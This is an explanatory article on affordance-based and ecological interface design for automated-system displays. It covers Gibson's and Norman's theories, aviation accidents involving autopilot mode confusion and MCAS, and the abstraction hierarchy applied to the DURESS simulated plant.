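# Perceptual and affordance-based design of displays for automated systems

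## What are direct perception and affordances?

Perceptual and affordance-based display design is an approach to building the screens people use to watch and control automated systems, such as power plants, autopilots and driver-assistance software. Designers try to draw the system's state and the actions still open to the operator, so that the operator can see both without working them out from numbers. The ideas come from two American psychologists. James J. Gibson argued that people perceive much of what matters around them directly, without inference, and coined the word *affordance* for the actions that surroundings make possible. Donald Norman brought the word into design in 1988 and changed its meaning. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the main method built on these ideas, ecological interface design, around 1990.

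Two control panels could show the state of a water tank that an automatic controller keeps topped up. The first has gauges for inflow (12 litres a minute), outflow (9 litres a minute), contents (60 litres) and maximum (80 litres). These give the operator all the necessary information, but to find out how long the tank will take to fill, the operator has to subtract 9 from 12 and divide the 20 litres of remaining room by the 3-litre surplus, which gives a little under seven minutes. The second panel has a drawing of the tank, filled to its current level, with a line at the maximum. A bar above the tank shows inflow and a bar below it shows outflow, on the same scale. A second line joins the ends of the two bars. It is vertical when the flows match and leans when inflow exceeds outflow, leaning further as the surplus grows.

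Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, describe two displays from Steamer, a computer-based training system. One had only a meter for the current water level, so a user who wanted to control how fast the water was rising had to watch for a while and compare remembered readings. The other showed the rate of change as a graphic, so the user could see directly what they wanted to control. However, they point out that the more closely a display fits one purpose, the less useful it is for others.

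### Light that a moving observer can use

Seeing that a line leans should be easier than subtracting one number from another. Gibson's explanation starts with the light that reaches the eye.

Most textbooks on vision begin by arguing that the brain must use prior knowledge to infer the likeliest scene, because the image in the eye is flat and infinitely many scenes could have produced it. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, sets out this argument along with Gibson's objection that it is circular. If seeing requires knowledge of the world, the argument must explain how anyone first got that knowledge. Gibson thought the ambiguity came from treating the input to vision as a still picture. People move, and the light reaching their eyes changes in lawful ways as they do.

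Gibson called the pattern of light arriving at a point from all the surrounding surfaces the *optic array*. Rogers (2021), in *Optic Flow*, explains that the array, unlike the image on the retina, exists whether or not an eye is there, so a researcher can ask what information the light contains before asking whether people use it. The array changes when the point of observation moves, and that change is *optic flow*.

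Gibson came across the flow pattern while running research on pilot testing and training for the US Army Air Force in the Second World War. As Warren tells it, Gibson's team mounted a camera in the nose of an aeroplane, filmed glide landings, projected the film and traced how each point on the ground moved. The points streamed outward from a single centre, and the centre lay exactly where the plane was heading. The geometry is simple. If the plane flies at speed V, a point at distance d and at an angle β from the direction of travel moves across the view at an angular speed of

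V sin β / d

A point directly ahead has β = 0 and appears still. All other points appear to move away from it, nearby ones faster than distant ones at the same angle. A pilot who can see the still point can therefore see the heading without calculating it from airspeed and altitude. Gibson's rule for steering was to keep that point on the place one wants to reach.

People seem to use optic flow to steer, though not on its own. Warren's group had volunteers walk towards a target in virtual reality while the software shifted the centre of the flow 10 degrees away from the true walking direction. With a lone target in the dark, people took the curved path that results from walking towards where the target appears. As the experimenters added textured surfaces, which increased the flow, the paths became straighter and closer to what the flow rule predicts.

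*Direct perception* is Gibson's term for picking up patterns of this kind without inference. The pattern must be *specific* to the property, meaning that physical law links the two so that, in the perceiver's normal surroundings, the pattern occurs only when the property is present. According to Warren, Gibson held that whenever people successfully perceive a physical property, some pattern must specify it, and researchers should look for that pattern. Warren stresses that Gibson did not claim people can perceive every physical property.

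### Time to contact

The best-known pattern of this kind concerns collisions. An approaching object fills more and more of the view, slowly at first and then very rapidly. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, notes that Gibson's 1979 book describes this *looming* but does not contain the ratio that turns it into a measure of time. That ratio, called *tau*, is credited to the psychologist David Lee, who worked out in the 1970s how a driver might use it for braking.

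Suppose an object of width S is at distance Z and closing at a steady speed V. For small angles, the visual angle it covers is θ = S/Z, in radians. That angle grows at the rate SV/Z². Divide the first by the second, and the width cancels:

θ ÷ (rate of growth of θ) = Z/V

Distance divided by speed is the time until contact. A driver could in principle get that time from the two optical quantities on the left, without knowing the distance or the speed.

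For example, a driver is closing at 20 metres a second on a stopped car that is 1.8 metres wide and 60 metres ahead. The car covers a visual angle of 1.8/60 = 0.03 radians, a bit under two degrees, and the angle is growing by 1.8 × 20/60² = 0.01 radians a second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives 3 seconds, the same as dividing the distance by the speed (60 ÷ 20). An obstacle twice as wide, twice as far off and approached twice as fast would cover the same angle, growing at the same rate. The driver could not tell the two apart from these quantities alone, but would not need to in order to judge the time to contact, which is three seconds in both cases.

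The ratio is correct only for small angles and a constant closing speed, according to *People Favour Imperfect Catching by Assuming a Stable World*, a paper on ball catching. Braking changes the closing speed, so Lee's proposal for braking used the rate at which tau itself changes. To stop exactly at the obstacle in the example, the driver must slow by a steady 3.3 metres per second every second, which takes six seconds. Tau falls from 3 to 0 in that time, or by half a second per second. This rate of change, −0.5, is the same whenever constant braking ends exactly at the target, and a driver who adjusts the brake to hold it will stop in the right place.

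*Visual Control of Braking* reports an experiment that tested this. Participants worked a brake while watching a simulated approach to an object. In some trials the object stood on a checkerboard floor, which supplied information about speed, distance and size. In others it had no background, so its expansion was the only information available. The average rate of change of tau during braking was −0.51, and neither the floor nor the object's size had an overall effect. This is good evidence that expansion is enough for the task, at least in a simulator.

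Bingham reports the researcher Brett Fajen's objection that the −0.5 rule does not specify when to start braking, given what the brakes can do. Three seconds is enough time for some vehicles to stop but not others.

### What an affordance is

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of Gibson's 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Gibson coined the noun because he found none in the dictionary for properties of the environment that are relative to a particular animal. A surface affords standing on if it is level, flat, and large and rigid enough for the animal. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a horse. Such a surface also affords sitting if it is knee-high, which is a different height for a child than for an adult. Likewise, "can be stopped for" is a property of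 the obstacle ahead, but only relative to a particular car and driver.

An affordance is a relation between an actor and its surroundings, and it does not depend on what the actor wants or notices. Gibson disagreed on this point with the Gestalt psychologists, an earlier school who had said that a postbox "invites" posting only when someone has a letter to post. He held that the postbox always affords posting to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal service, even though the person's interest in it changes.

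Warren and Suzanne Whang measured this relation by having large and small adults walk through gaps of varying width and recording when they began to turn their shoulders. Large people turned at wider gaps. But when Warren and Whang divided gap width by shoulder width, the results for the two groups fell on the same curve, and both groups began to turn at a ratio of 1.3. When participants judged gaps by eye without walking through them, the threshold for both groups was 1.16.

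Warren and Whang thought the light reaching the eye might already specify a gap's width relative to the body, so that people would not need to compare the gap with a remembered body width. For someone standing on level ground, the width of a gap as a multiple of the person's eye height is 2 tan β / tan α, where α is the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the gap and β is half the angle the gap spans from side to side. Shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, so this ratio could mark the boundary between passable and impassable gaps. To test this, Warren and Whang raised the floor behind a viewing screen without telling the participants. Raising the floor makes α smaller, so by the formula the gap should look wider. As predicted, participants accepted narrower gaps than before. The result shows that people rely on eye height, but it does not by itself settle whether inference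 is also involved.

People can also misperceive affordances. Gibson's example is an adult who walks into a closed glass door. The door affords collision, but the light coming through it has the pattern of an open doorway. "A little dirt on the surface, or highlights, would have saved him," Gibson wrote. Designers of displays for automation spend much of their time looking for similar visible cues to what a system affords.

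### Norman's version, and his two corrections

Norman's 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* grew out of his struggles with taps, light switches and doors during a sabbatical in England. He wanted to explain how people know what to do with an object they haven't seen before. He argued that a well-designed object provides the clues in its appearance, and he used the word "affordance" in his explanation.

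That changed the meaning of the word, which came to cover both the possible action and the way a person finds out about it. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, compare the two definitions line by line. In 1988, Norman used the word to refer to "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", and added in an endnote that affordances result from mental interpretation, based on past knowledge and experience. Gibson's definition excluded past knowledge. For Gibson, a door with no handle or push plate affords opening to anyone strong enough to push it. On McGrenere and Ho's reading of Norman, the affordance exists only if something on the door indicates how it opens and the person has learned to interpret that.

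Designers eagerly adopted the term "affordance" but used it loosely. McGrenere and Ho reviewed nineteen papers, mostly from the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found that eight followed Gibson's usage, six followed Norman's and five followed neither.

Norman's first correction came in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999), prompted by an online discussion in which designers kept saying that they had "put an affordance" on the screen. Norman wrote that the book should have said *perceived affordance* throughout, meaning an action that the user takes to be possible. A computer with a mouse already affords clicking on every pixel, so drawing a button only gives the user a reason to think that clicking there will do something useful. Much of what people know about screens is also convention. For example, nothing in the nature of a scroll bar requires that dragging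 it down move the text up.

McGrenere and Ho only partly accept this. They agree that users have to learn how a scroll bar works, but they consider scrolling a real affordance that the programmer built into the software, and say that only the sign for it is conventional. Their distinction matters for automation because an operator cares mainly about whether a click will close the valve, not about the click itself.

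The second correction came in a 2008 column for the magazine *Interactions*, *Signifiers, not affordances*, in which Norman told designers to forget affordances and provide *signifiers*. A signifier is any perceptible cue that a person can interpret meaningfully, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. An empty railway platform, for example, is an accidental signifier that the train has probably gone, though it would be unreliable at a busy station. Accidental signifiers are easy to lose when a machine goes digital. The thickness of the remaining pages in a printed book shows how much of the story is left, but an electronic book has no such cue unless a designer adds one. By the time of the preface to the revised *Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman had settled on a simple division in which affordances define what actions are possible and signifiers specify how people discover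 them.

### When the cue and the action come apart

Gaver (1991) had already separated the two in *Technology Affordances*, eight years before Norman's first correction. Gaver asked whether an action is possible and whether perceptible information suggests that it is. The yes-or-no answers form a grid of four cells. Gaver's examples were doors and on-screen buttons, but a car's cruise control can illustrate every cell.

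| | A cue suggests the action | No cue suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is possible** | *Perceptible affordance*: a lit "cancel" button switches the system off. | *Hidden affordance*: pressing the accelerator overrides the set speed for a moment, but nothing in the car indicates this. |
| **The action is impossible** | *False affordance*: the "resume" button stays lit after a sensor fault has locked the system, and pressing it does nothing. | *Correct rejection*: the system cannot steer, and nothing suggests that it can. |

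McGrenere and Ho object to the term "false affordance" because the information in that cell is false and the affordance does not exist. Separating the two helps a designer decide whether to change the resume button's light or the system's lock.

Some affordances can be perceived only after acting on others. People can see that a lever-type door handle can be grasped, but they feel that it turns only once they are holding it. Gaver calls these *sequential* affordances. Others are *nested*, as pulling the handle is nested within opening the door. Much of an operator's work is nested in this way, because operators open valves to achieve some further goal.

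### Two gulfs, and a third party

Hutchins and colleagues describe the user's side of the same problem as two gaps. The *gulf of execution* lies between what a person wants and the commands the system accepts, so the person has to work out what they can do. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between what the system displays and a judgement about whether the goal has been met, so the person has to work out what happened. The water-level meter in Steamer left a wide gulf of evaluation, and the rate display narrowed it.

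Practice can hide a gulf between a user's intentions and an interface's commands. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of vi, a text editor with cryptic commands, who thinks "delete that word" and finds that the fingers have already typed "dw". The editor feels direct to that user because of years of repetition, but it is still opaque to a new user. "Direct" here describes how an interface feels, whereas Gibson's claim is about perception, and researchers still dispute whether anyone perceives things on a screen directly in his sense.

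Both gulfs assume a person who acts and a system that responds. In *supervisory control*, the automation does most of the acting, while a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Pilots using an autopilot work this way, as does the operator of the water tank. The controller may open the inlet valve without a request from the operator, so the answer to "what happened?" has to include what the controller did and which target level it was holding. The controller also affects what the operator can do. An operator who sees the level nearing the maximum can close the inlet by hand, but if the controller is still in automatic mode and its target level is set too high, it will reopen the valve a few seconds later. The valve affords lasting closure only to someone who has first switched the controller to manual, and a picture of the valve alone does not show that.

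## Why do operators lose track of what an automated system is doing?

An operator who closes a tank valve by hand, only for the controller to reopen it, has lost track of one setting. Airline crews have lost track of much more, and much of the best evidence on how this happens comes from aviation, because investigators reconstruct air accidents almost second by second.

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed missing feedback. He disagreed with the common explanation that machines have taken over so much of the work that people are no longer involved enough to follow it. He compared a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. Neither captain is flying. If the plane starts pulling to one side, the autopilot corrects for it without alerting anyone, while the first officer would probably mention having to correct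 more and more.

The same problem can occur without automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated. The first officer had pointed out that they were too low and got no reply, which was normal for this captain.

Norman argues that designers leave out feedback because the automation doesn't need it. An autopilot that holds the wings level has met its specification, whether or not the crew knows how much it is correcting. In one incident, an airliner leaked fuel from one side while the autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance by turning the control wheel. The wheel was right in front of the pilots, but neither noticed it had turned until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a simulator, the flight engineer also missed the turned wheel, despite having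 read the incident report.

### An autopilot at its limit

Norman's other example of silent compensation is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985. In Norman's summary, an engine slowly lost power, the autopilot compensated until it could do no more, and the crew then had too little time to work out what was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) contradicts an important part of this account. It says the crew already knew about the engine, because the flight engineer had told the captain, and they were trying to restart it.

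A 747 with a dead outer right engine tends to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move the rudder. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, first by about 7 degrees, then 20, and at 10:13:43 by 22.9 degrees, its limit. The plane began to roll right, and fifty seconds later it was banked at 23 degrees. When the captain, who was watching the airspeed fall, disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50, the bank had reached 64 degrees. The plane went into cloud, rolled right over and dived. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, and all 274 people on board survived.

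The crew couldn't easily see how little control the autopilot had left. For most of the three and a half minutes before the upset, the attitude indicator showed the wings nearly level, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees. The control wheel did show the problem, but it was outside the captain's usual scan of the instruments, and its angle means little to a pilot who doesn't have the 22.9-degree figure in mind. The captain could have corrected the problem at any point by applying left rudder, or could have disconnected the autopilot early and felt the pull directly, as the training manual recommended.

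The NTSB blamed the captain's distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot, and made no recommendations. It also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, which is close to Norman's point and suggests a possible display. A bar showing the autopilot's correction as a share of its maximum would have been almost nine-tenths full more than a minute and a half before the captain disconnected the autopilot. It is less clear whether a captain focused on the airspeed would have looked at the bar.

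Norman did not claim to know how to provide such feedback in general. A programmer could easily write a check for excessive wheel movement or a fuel leak, but the next problem will involve some other system. Adding an alarm for each possibility makes things worse, because crews must then handle many unreliable alarms.

### What is it doing, why, and what next?

Earl Wiener, who studied the crews of early computerised airliners, reported in 1989 that pilots kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Many of these questions concern *modes*, the settings that determine how a machine responds to a given input. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Such an error happens only when a person has lost track of the mode and the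 machine responds to the same input differently in each mode.

Designers add modes because they are useful, but Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that every extra way of doing a task gives the pilot more to know and more to watch. They also argue that more autonomous systems create new kinds of mode problem. A simple device changes mode when someone switches it, but an autopilot can change modes by itself, for example when it reaches a chosen altitude. A pilot who has made no mistake at the controls may therefore still be wrong about which mode the autopilot is in.

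Mode confusion of this kind is one source of what Sarter and Woods call *automation surprises*, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, attributes mode problems partly to people misidentifying the current mode, but also to their not understanding how it behaves or being unable to predict it. A clearer label would therefore not prevent every surprise, because a pilot can read a mode's name correctly and still not know what the aircraft will do next.

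### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain in darkness and cloud on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. At approach speed, that angle means losing about 800 feet a minute, but the autopilot received a command to descend at 3,300 feet a minute.

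Pilots could give this autopilot either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, using the same knob and display window for both. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33", because the window left off the last two zeros. Letters beside the number indicated the mode, but the digits were three times as large. The button for switching modes was some way from the knob, and an identical-looking button with a different function was right next to the knob.

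The Commission of Investigation could not prove that the crew had confused the two modes, though it thought this probable. Reported incidents suggested that crews made this kind of error, and failed to notice it for some time, about once in every 100,000 flying hours. In all the scenarios that it took seriously, the crew also failed to notice the steep descent during the 59 seconds before impact. They had several places to look:

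| Where the crew could look | What it showed | Why they could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot panel | "-33", with small letters for the mode | It closely resembles "-3.3". |
| Mode line on the main flight display | The active mode, with a box around it for ten seconds after a change | Pilots can read it only by looking almost straight at it. |
| Vertical speed scale | A needle at the end of its travel and two amber digits | The needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, so the digits had to be decoded. |
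| Flight director | Guidance bars, neatly centred | Centred bars mean that the aircraft is following the command, which it was. |
| Altimeter | Height falling quickly | Spotting the error meant comparing height with distance and the chart. |
| Navigation display | A detailed map seen from above | It had no side view of the descent or the ground. |

The flight director is the most troubling of these because it compared what the aircraft was doing with what the autopilot had been set to do, and the two matched. Nothing compared the setting with what the captain meant. Airbus taught pilots to set a value on the panel and then check it on the main flight display. This worked for heading, altitude and speed, but the display did not show the target angle or rate of descent.

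The captain extended the airbrakes twenty-eight seconds before impact, evidently after seeing on the main display that the aircraft was going too fast. The Commission estimated that the vertical speed digits on the same display had been amber for about twelve seconds by then. The captain dealt with the speed without asking what was causing it. The crew could still have pulled up at that point, since stopping the descent in simulations took about seven seconds through the autopilot and five by hand. The controls for doing so were in plain view, but the crew did not think they needed them.

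Poor displays were only part of the problem. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and they hardly discussed the descent. The captain had also been surprised less than seven weeks earlier, when another A320 began descending at 5,000 feet a minute as the autopilot was levelling off, and neither the airline nor Airbus could explain why. The Commission of Investigation found no major fault in how the instruments presented the flight path. It concluded that they worked for a crew who already knew their flight path, but could not adequately warn a crew who were mistaken about it.

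The aircraft had no ground proximity alarm. One might have sounded about 18 seconds before impact, but the investigators were wary of assuming that this would have given the crew enough time, because crews in earlier accidents had disbelieved such alarms when they contradicted what the crews believed about their position.

The Commission's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* asked Airbus to show the target on the main display in unambiguous units. It also called for a study of better vertical information on new aircraft, such as a side view with high ground marked. The FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, records that the panel now shows such a rate as "-3300". This makes the two entries much harder to confuse, though a pilot still has to look at them.

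### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX to crash did not know that the system pushing the plane's nose down existed, whereas the crew of Air Inter 148 knew that their autopilot had two ways of descending. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports that a Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed after twelve minutes on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and that an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa crashed after six minutes on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

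The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to Barshi in *Analyses of the Boeing 737-MAX Accidents*, Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. The US House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had removed references to MCAS from pilots' material, and that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on many of the aircraft.

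The pilots did have one cue, a pair of large wheels beside their knees that turn whenever the tail's angle changes. But the wheels turn in the same way for the pilots' thumb switches, the autopilot, an older automatic trim system and MCAS, so their movement does not show which of these is causing it. The bad sensor had also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. A MAX pilot quoted in *MAX Saga Spotlights Flight-Deck Human Factors*, an *Aviation Week* article, said this warning would drown out the noise of the wheels. MCAS also worked in bursts, pausing when the pilots corrected it and starting again a few seconds later, so it did not look much like the continuous runaway that crews had trained for.

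The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches between their seats that cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. A different Lion Air crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. The crew on the fatal flight never did, and kept countering MCAS with the thumb switches until they lost control. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew did cut the power. But the tail was already so far out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheels by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Cutting the power worked only while the speed was low enough or the tail was close enough to its proper position, and no instrument showed the crew that it would soon stop being enough.

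*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe, 2022) calls the case a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency". Transparency is the degree to which a display reveals what an automated agent is doing and why. The paper notes that researchers had defined, modelled and tested transparency but had hardly examined real crews' experiences, and it draws lessons for nuclear power. Its description fits the Lion Air crash very well but the Ethiopian one less completely, since the Ethiopian crew found the right switches and still could not recover. A display that explained MCAS might not have saved them unless it also showed, early enough, that they needed to bring the stabilizer back before cutting power to its trim motor.

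### Observability and directability

*How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* (Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods, 2002) names two properties that automation needs for people to work with it. *Observability* is how well an operator can tell what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Directability* is how easily the operator can redirect it without switching it off.

They distinguish observability from the availability of data. Data is available if it is somewhere in the room, but whether the process is observable depends on how much work the operator has to do to interpret that data. By this standard, the wheel on the China Airlines flight and the "-33" on the Air Inter panel were available, but neither made the automation observable, because the pilots had to know where to look, remember what was normal and work out the difference when something else needed their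 attention more.

More data of the same sort can make it harder for operators to keep track of an automated system. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe operators looking at a huge field of data through a small screen, as if through a keyhole, and missing the one item that matters. Christoffersen and Woods ask for displays that highlight changes and events, help people anticipate what comes next, and form patterns people can read at a glance. Showing the current angle of a control wheel against its limit, with its recent trend, does all three to some extent, while the number alone does none of them.

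Raw data does not improve directability either, since a reading does not give the operator a new way to intervene or show what an intervention would do. On the previous 737, one of the two cut-out switches stopped the automatic trim but left the pilots' thumb switches working, whereas on the MAX either switch disabled both. A MAX crew who had correctly worked out that the automation was at fault therefore had to give up their own electric trim to turn it off, and move the tail by hand.

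## How does a designer work out what the display must show?

A bar showing how much control the autopilot had left might have helped the crew of China Airlines 006, but a designer would have had to foresee the need for it. Ecological interface design is meant to help operators handle problems that designers did not foresee. Rasmussen and Vicente (1989) first proposed it in *Coping with Human Errors through System Design*. They argued that training cannot remove human error because some errors come from the same adaptive habits that let people learn.

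Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort events by how familiar they are to operators and whether designers anticipated them. Operators deal with routine events often and know what to do. Other events are rare, but designers anticipated them and provided a procedure or an automatic safeguard. When an event is one that nobody anticipated, operators have to improvise. Rasmussen's laboratory at Risø in Denmark reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose from unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have.

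After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, control room designers commonly listed possible faults and worked out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that such a list cannot include unforeseen faults. Analysing operators' tasks has the same weakness, because it covers only the tasks that designers already know about. A display tailored to one sequence of steps can also get in the way of others. Their method therefore starts with the work domain, which is the system itself, described apart from any particular task or operator. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, add that starting there makes the method suitable for radical redesigns, whereas starting from users and their current tasks tends to produce small improvements to the existing display.

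### Faults as broken constraints

A working system obeys constraints, and a fault breaks at least one of them, so a display that shows those constraints can help with a fault that nobody thought of. If 12 litres a minute flow into a water tank and 9 flow out, the level should rise. If it falls, the operator can see that something is wrong, perhaps a leak or a bad sensor. Mass is still conserved if the tank leaks, but water is leaving by a route that doesn't exist in a working tank.

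This works only if the display shows every variable in the constraint. If it omits the outflow, a falling level might just mean that demand is high. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the display must cover all the constraints that matter to the system's goals.

Traditional control rooms gave each sensor its own gauge. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, imagine tying a shoe this way. The operator types commands to two robot arms and watches fifteen dials, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The dials show every position, but the operator would find it very hard to tell from them whether the laces formed a bow.

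The same example exposes a limit of their own method. If a lace snapped, it would be useful to know its tension, but there is no dial for tension because the designer didn't think it mattered. An ecological display also contains only the properties its designer chose. It can reveal an unforeseen fault if the fault disturbs a relationship the designer anticipated. Vicente and Rasmussen reply that conservation of mass and energy holds whatever goes wrong, and that the original design of the plant limits what operators can do about it, so a display that covers both still gives them useful information.

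### The abstraction hierarchy

To find the constraints, the designer draws up an *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes the same system several times over in different terms. Rasmussen found five levels useful for industrial plants:

- **Functional purpose:** what the system is for.
- **Abstract function:** the flows and stores of mass, energy, information or value that the purposes depend on.
- **Generalized function:** standard processes such as heating, pumping and storing.
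- **Physical function:** the components, their settings and the connections between them.
- **Physical form:** where the components are and what they look like.

*Means-ends links* join each level to the next. Moving up from any item gives the reason for it, and moving down gives the means of achieving it. For example, a heater supplies heat, which the plant needs to keep its energy in balance. These links distinguish the hierarchy from an ordinary parts list, which might group a pump under "building 2" regardless of its purpose. An operator who starts from a goal that is not being met can follow the links down and ignore every component that does not affect it.

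Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) connect this to Gibson by arranging his examples of affordances in a hierarchy. Walking, swimming and climbing are all means of getting somewhere, which a person might want to do to find privacy or to help someone. Whether a pond affords swimming matters to someone who wants to cross it but not to someone who wants a drink. Psychologists had mostly studied affordances one at a time, and the hierarchy shows how they depend on each other.

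### DURESS, level by level

Their worked example is DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant for research. Two streams of water, A and B, can each feed either of two reservoirs. Each stream has a pump (PA or PB), a main valve (VA or VB) and a branch valve for each reservoir (VA1 and VA2, or VB1 and VB2). Each reservoir has a heater (HTR1 or HTR2). In DURESS II, a later version that researchers used in many experiments, the operator also controls an outlet valve on each reservoir (VO1 or VO2).

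The operator has to keep reservoir 1 at 40 °C and reservoir 2 at 20 °C, while supplying as much water from each as outside users demand. The controls take effect only after a delay, and heating an empty reservoir damages it. For reservoir 1 of DURESS II, the hierarchy looks like this:

| Level | Reservoir 1 |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keep the temperature T1 at 40 °C and meet the demand for water, D1. |
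| Abstract function | Mass: inflow MI1, outflow MO1 and stored volume V1. Energy: inflow EI1, outflow EO1 and stored energy E1. |
| Generalized function | Supply, store and remove water; supply, store and remove heat. The variables are the flow through each pipe and the heating rate. |
| Physical function | Settings of pumps PA and PB, valves VA, VA1, VB, VB1 and VO1, and heater HTR1. |
| Physical form | The location and appearance of the pumps, pipes, valves, heater and reservoir. |

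Most of the physics is at the level of abstract function. The volume of water changes at a rate of

(MI1 − MO1) / ρ

where MI1 and MO1 are the masses of water flowing in and out each second and ρ is the density of water. The stored energy changes at a rate of

EI1 − EO1

where EI1 is the heat that arrives with the incoming water plus the heat from the heater, and EO1 is the heat that leaves with the outgoing water. Counting energy from 0 °C, the temperature is

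T1 = E1 / (ρ c V1)

where c is the specific heat of water, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree.

The last equation contains the volume, so an operator who changes the volume may also change the temperature. Suppose the reservoir holds 100 litres at 40 °C. If the operator lets in 25 litres at 10 °C with the heater off and the outlet closed, the temperature falls to (100 × 40 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 34 °C. The heater has no effect on volume in this model, so it makes sense to steady the volume first and then adjust the temperature. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment on a similar plant in which most participants had worked this out after 12 trials.

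The hierarchy also shows where such side effects come from. Temperature depends on volume by definition, so no redesign could change that. Other side effects come from the plant's design, in which each stream supplies both water and heat energy, and both reservoirs draw on the same two streams. Opening a valve to fill one reservoir can therefore reduce the flow to the other. Giving each reservoir its own stream would prevent this, but the operator could then no longer switch both reservoirs to one stream when a pump fails.

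Suppose that T1 starts to fall for no obvious reason. The operator first checks the volume, which is steady, and then the stored energy, which is dropping. The energy outflow is normal but the inflow is low, and the shortfall is in the heater's contribution. The heater's setting hasn't changed, yet its heating rate is zero, so the heater has failed. The operator has traced the problem from a purpose to a component in a few steps without looking at reservoir 2. The last step required comparing two levels, the heater's setting and its actual heating rate. Similarly, the operator can identify a blocked valve because it is open but no water flows through it.

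An ordinary diagram of the plant would show the temperatures, the demands, and the components with their settings. It would leave out the flows and balances in the middle of the hierarchy, so the operator would have to work them out. Vicente and Rasmussen's display shows them as shapes whose geometry follows the equations.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to show. To decide how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen use Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. *Skill-based* behaviour is smooth and automatic, like keeping a car in its lane. In *rule-based* behaviour, a familiar cue triggers a learned response, as when a driver sees brake lights ahead and slows down. *Knowledge-based* behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, which people do when no learned rule fits.

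People can use skills and rules quickly and with little effort, but these depend on familiarity. In new situations people can reason instead, which is slow and sometimes goes badly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) cite an experiment by Egon Brunswik, who had people solve a size-judgement problem either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the spread of their answers was more than ten times that of the answers judged by eye. Many small errors are easier to tolerate in a control room than one enormous one, though Vicente and Rasmussen warn against concluding that perception is always better.

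People also rely on what they can see even when it is incomplete. In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people judged the likely causes of a failure from a branching diagram. When some branches were left out, people, including technical experts, tended to neglect those causes. In another study, people did worse on managers' decision problems with a deliberately incomplete diagram than with no diagram. A display that leaves out part of the work domain may therefore do harm, which is another reason to analyse the whole domain.

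The display should never force operators to reason harder than the task requires, but it should support them when they do have to reason. Vicente and Rasmussen derive a principle for each kind of behaviour.

To support skills, the display should let operators act on it directly, and its graphics should combine into larger units the same way the operator's movements do. In DURESS, for instance, the operator changes a valve's setting by dragging a pointer along a scale.

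When operators act by rules, each cue they use should correspond consistently to one constraint in the work domain. Operators at Three Mile Island judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling system by the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This usually worked, but during the accident steam formed elsewhere in the system and the level stopped being a reliable guide. The operators wrongly concluded that there was plenty of water. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have shown directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point.

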